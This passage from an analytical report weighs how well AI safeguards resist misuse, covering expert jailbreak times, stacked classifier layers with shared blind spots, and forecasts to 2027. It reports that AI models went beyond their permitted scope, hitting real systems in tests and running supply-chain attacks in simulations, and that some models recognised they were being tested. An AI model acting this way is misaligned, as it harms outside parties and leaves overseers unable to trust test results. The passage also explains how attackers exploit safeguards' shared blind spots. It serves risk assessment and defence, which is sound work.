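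The unevenness arises partly because some classifiers cover only one subject, and a company may put its strongest safeguards on only some of its products. The institute also suggests that misuse is easier to prevent in a subject with few harmless uses, because strict blocking inconveniences fewer people. This would make requests about biological weapons easier to block than requests about hacking, where defenders and attackers ask for much of the same help.

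These times do not directly measure danger. The institute's measure of compliance doesn't show whether an answer is correct or whether a novice could use it. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But a novice may not need to develop one, because an expert can publish a jailbreak that others can copy until the company blocks it.

#### What the institute found in 2026

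The later results from the institute (UK AISI) come from separate tests, not from a repeat of the 2025 comparison. Its *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February the institute introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In the spring, the institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against malicious hacking. The experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, The Decoder reports. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in conversations where the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

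Six hours is close to the best result for biology in 2025, when one model's safeguards on other subjects took only 10 minutes to break. Companies may have extended their stronger defences to cover hacking requests as their models have become better at hacking, but the comparison is loose because the models and requests differed. The time needed also depends on what counts as success. The institute's testers took longer to break Fable 5's safeguards when they wanted several steps of a task instead of a single answer.

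Automation may soon make hours of expert work a poor measure of robustness. An expert might spend a month building a program that can break each new system in an afternoon without supervision. The human effort per system would then fall even if every system had become more robust. Testers could also report how many requests and how much computation each attack used.

### Can such a record support a forecast?

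Counts of public failures are a weak basis for a forecast, because nobody knows how many attempts lie behind them. The number of failures that become public is

attempts × success rate × share of successes that become public.

Suppose that in one year attackers make 10,000 attempts, 5% succeed, and 2% of the successes become public. The public hears of 10 failures. The next year attackers make 100,000 attempts, 1% succeed, and 3% of the successes become public, so the public hears of 30. The number of publicly known failures triples even though each attempt is a fifth as likely to succeed.

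A test with a known number of attempts is much more informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of one of the institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations. The estimated rate is therefore 21%, with a margin from about 11% to 35%. This rate doesn't measure how often a deployed safeguard fails, because the model had internet access in that test and ran without the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's general products.

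Even a company that searches its own records can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins to real systems, which the company disclosed in July. In August, while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, Anthropic found a fourth in relevant transcripts that the search had overlooked.

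Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly good evidence that the count of such break-ins is now complete, though any search that relies on Claude could miss a kind of incident Claude does not recognise. Outside scrutiny can also affect which incidents are known, since Anthropic might have found the fourth case later, or never, without METR's request.

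#### What outside reviewers can publish

Outside reviewers depend on companies for much of their evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said the companies had removed little that mattered to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help competitors. This is a legitimate reason, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

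Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a more basic problem is that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether a good result on an alignment benchmark means the model is safer or only that training taught it to do well on the benchmark.

#### Changing tests and better attackers

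Comparisons over time are also less reliable because the tests change. The UK AI Security Institute sometimes receives a model before its release or with different safeguards from the public version. It also found in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes the agent's measured ability and the apparent rate of progress. Measured robustness could also change if testers give an automated attacker more computation.

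Attackers improve as well. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. In a simple model,

time to break a system = difficulty of breaking it ÷ attackers' skill.

If the testers became twice as skilled during the six months between the two systems, a fortyfold rise in time would mean an eightyfold rise in difficulty, so the measured time would understate the progress. But time is the more relevant figure for a company worried about real attackers, because those attackers improve too.

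Selective reporting undermines any claim that failures are becoming more or less common, but not the finding that failure classes return, since one verified case proves that a failure is still possible. There is better evidence that the best-defended systems have become harder to break, from a team that has published its results for every system it tested. Even so, that evidence covers few systems and reveals little about the weaker ones that an attacker might choose instead.

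### Why stacked layers disappoint

Companies respond to these failures partly by adding layers of safeguards. Three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests let through only 0.1% if their misses are independent, but much more if they tend to miss the same requests.

Suppose that half of each layer's misses come from a blind spot common to all three. That blind spot covers 5% of harmful requests, and all of these get through. Among the other 95%, each layer misses about one in 19 independently. In general, if each of *k* layers misses a share *m*, and a share *s* lies in the common blind spot, the share that gets past all of them is

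*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*))^*k*.

With *m* = 10% and *s* = 5%, three layers let through about 5.01%, roughly 50 times as much as independent layers would.

| Number of layers | Independent misses | Half of the misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

The second layer helps a good deal, but further layers of the same kind add almost nothing. Shrinking the blind spot from 5% to 4% would help more than adding a hundred more layers, even if each layer still missed 10% in total.

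A developer can measure how much the layers' misses overlap by running 10,000 harmful requests through each layer separately. If all three layers miss about 10 of the same requests, their misses look independent, whereas 500 shared misses would mean they have a large blind spot in common. The result depends on the test requests, and a developer can't include a disguise they haven't thought of.

The 5% also applies only to requests chosen in advance. An attacker who finds the blind spot can put every later request into it, and the layers then stop almost none of them. This would help explain how the institute's universal jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

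Safeguards share blind spots partly because they use the same evidence. If a task is split into harmless-looking parts, a second classifier that checks one message at a time would not help much. A review of everything an account has done could help, because it uses different information. A limit on an agent's actions could also help, because it works even if nobody recognises the harm. Anthropic's pairing of an internal probe with an external classifier also draws on different kinds of information.

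### What the adaptation buffer buys

Even a safeguard that eventually fails can be useful if it fails late enough. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly. As more developers become able to build such a model, it becomes very hard to ensure that all of them protect it. Strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay when an ability becomes cheap and widely available to criminals.

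The institute calls the resulting gap an "adaptation buffer". It starts when defenders know about or anticipate a dangerous ability and ends when malicious people can use it in practice. In the meantime, software companies can repair flaws, governments can strengthen rules and other institutions can prepare.

A simple formula shows what determines its length:

buffer = *w* + min(*J*, *L* + *r*).

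Here *w* is the warning that defenders get before the first model's release, *J* is how long that model's safeguards keep the ability from attackers, *L* is the time until an open-weight model catches up, and *r* is the time it takes someone to remove that model's refusals. If *w* is one month, *L* is six months and *r* is close to zero, safeguards that hold for two months give defenders a buffer of three months. Safeguards that hold for six months give them seven months, and so do safeguards that hold for ten years, because attackers can use the open-weight model after about six months.

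Estimates of *L* differ. In December 2025, the institute put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. By July 2026, UK AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

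The general range of four to eight months comes from two kinds of test. The UK AI Security Institute calculated a gap of about four months from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines mainstream benchmarks. METR's tests, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, gave a gap of up to eight months.

The institute suggests that the difference may arise because developers who trail the leaders put more effort into mainstream benchmarks, or because their models have more trouble with long tasks. Either would make a general score a poor guide to how soon a model can carry out a whole attack. The estimates based on hacking tests are more relevant for hacking.

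If the institute's estimated lag of four to seven months holds for Fable 5, released in June 2026, open-weight models with similar hacking ability should appear between October 2026 and January 2027. GLM-5.3 can already build complete software exploits on its own. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable may still prevent harm after that, since some attackers will use whatever is easiest, but they would no longer keep the ability scarce.

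Whether several months is enough depends on the danger. A software company can fix a known flaw in days, although its customers may take much longer to install the fix. Preparing hospitals and laboratories for a new biological threat would probably take years. Filtering dangerous biology out of open-weight models' training data could allow more time to prepare, but it may not prevent the threat. In October 2026, UK AISI found that such filtering was effective and selective in models of proteins, but might not withstand fine-tuning.

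### Is the risk low because of the safeguards?

Attacks are taking longer, which looks like real progress and also gives the company more chances to notice them. Suppose an attacker sends one request a minute and monitoring has a 1% chance of catching each one. A ten-minute attack has about a 10% chance of being caught, and a seven-hour attack has a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.99^420). This assumes the company can connect the requests to one person and act in time. In the 2025 hacking campaign, it did not act in time for every victim.

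In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (harmful aims or behaviour that the company did not intend) was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

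If limited ability is the main protection, a good record with one generation is weak evidence about the next. A year earlier, METR (2025) had similarly agreed in its review of Claude Opus 4 that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. The verdict stayed the same while models became much more capable, so it may hold for some time. But limited capabilities will no longer be a reason for it once a model has the missing abilities.

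Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. The report acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, in which case the earlier models' good results are less reliable as evidence.

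The same risk report also covers models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can therefore be right that the present danger is small and still be late to recognise that its models have crossed a warning threshold.

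People disagree about what the company would do then. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the third version of Anthropic's safety policy for abandoning the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed to costly precautions, including strong biological safeguards and a delay to Mythos. These precautions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial loss, but they do not establish a rule for when it must.

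METR's judgement has limits too. The October review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers had no comparable evidence about what would have happened with the same models and weaker safeguards, so their division of credit between ability and safeguards is expert opinion rather than measurement.

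The two readings mostly concern different dangers. The institute's hours measure how well a product resists people who want to misuse it, while METR was judging harmful actions by the model itself. A jailbreak that takes seven hours is a good sign for resistance to misuse, but it is almost no evidence about how the model itself will act. Safeguards against misuse have improved, but this does not show that a company could safely deploy a much more capable model with the same controls.

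New generations also don't reliably behave better or worse than earlier ones. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other organisations rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute found that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested.

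### Predictions to the end of 2027

These predictions assume that companies keep releasing more capable models at about the present rate. The probabilities are judgements based on the record, not the output of a statistical model. A "leading" model is one of the five most capable of its kind when it comes out.

| Class | Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A developer reports a new failure in sessions longer than those it had tested | 90% | Developers publish failure rates by session length, and the rates stay flat up to the longest ordinary sessions |
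| Fine-tuning | Someone removes the refusals of every leading open-weight model within a month of its release | 97% | One such model keeps its refusals through a month of public attempts, with no loss of ability |
| Disguised request | Government testers find universal jailbreaks in most leading closed models they test, but need over seven hours of expert work for the best-defended subject | 65% | They fail on most of these models, or break the best-defended subject in less time |
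| Capability gain | A new model gets past an unchanged control that stopped its predecessor | 85% | Developers test unchanged controls on two successive generations, and the controls hold each time |
| Developer change | A faulty edit or update causes a visible failure in a leading chatbot, and the company reverses it within a week | 95% | No such failure occurs, or every one lasts longer than a week |

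If the five predictions were independent, the chance that all of them come true would be about 46%, so at least one will probably be wrong.

The prediction about fine-tuning is the most likely to hold because attackers need no new technique, and once one of them succeeds, everyone can use the result. A defence would have to withstand attackers who can take as long as they like. Filtering the training data could make a model less dangerous even after fine-tuning removes its refusals, but that would not refute the prediction, which concerns only refusals.

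The prediction about disguised requests is the least certain because it has two parts. The first, that jailbreaks will still exist, seems much more likely than the second, about how long experts will need to find them. Automated attacks could cut that time to minutes, or classifiers could improve so much that testers run out of time before they find anything. We would learn something from either result, but little from another announcement that testers had broken a model if it didn't include a figure for the effort.

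Refuting the prediction for distribution shift would require data that developers do not currently publish. OpenAI reported its 2026 improvements without the underlying failure rates, so outsiders could not tell whether long conversations were still more dangerous than short ones. If companies published failure rates for sessions of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 turns, the prediction would be much easier to prove wrong, because they could show that the problem had gone.

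The effect of capability gain is similarly hard to isolate, because developers rarely leave a control unchanged when they build a stronger model. They could test the old control on the new model in isolation before replacing it. If the control held, that would be evidence that some safeguards can last for more than one generation, and developers would learn of any failure before anyone else had access to the model.

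One careless edit anywhere would fulfil the prediction about developer changes, so its second half, about how long faults last, is more useful. Companies reversed the visible faults of 2025 within hours or days, while the hole in Lockdown Mode may have lasted for seven months. If visible faults also began to last for weeks, that would suggest products had become too complicated for developers to find the cause by undoing recent changes.
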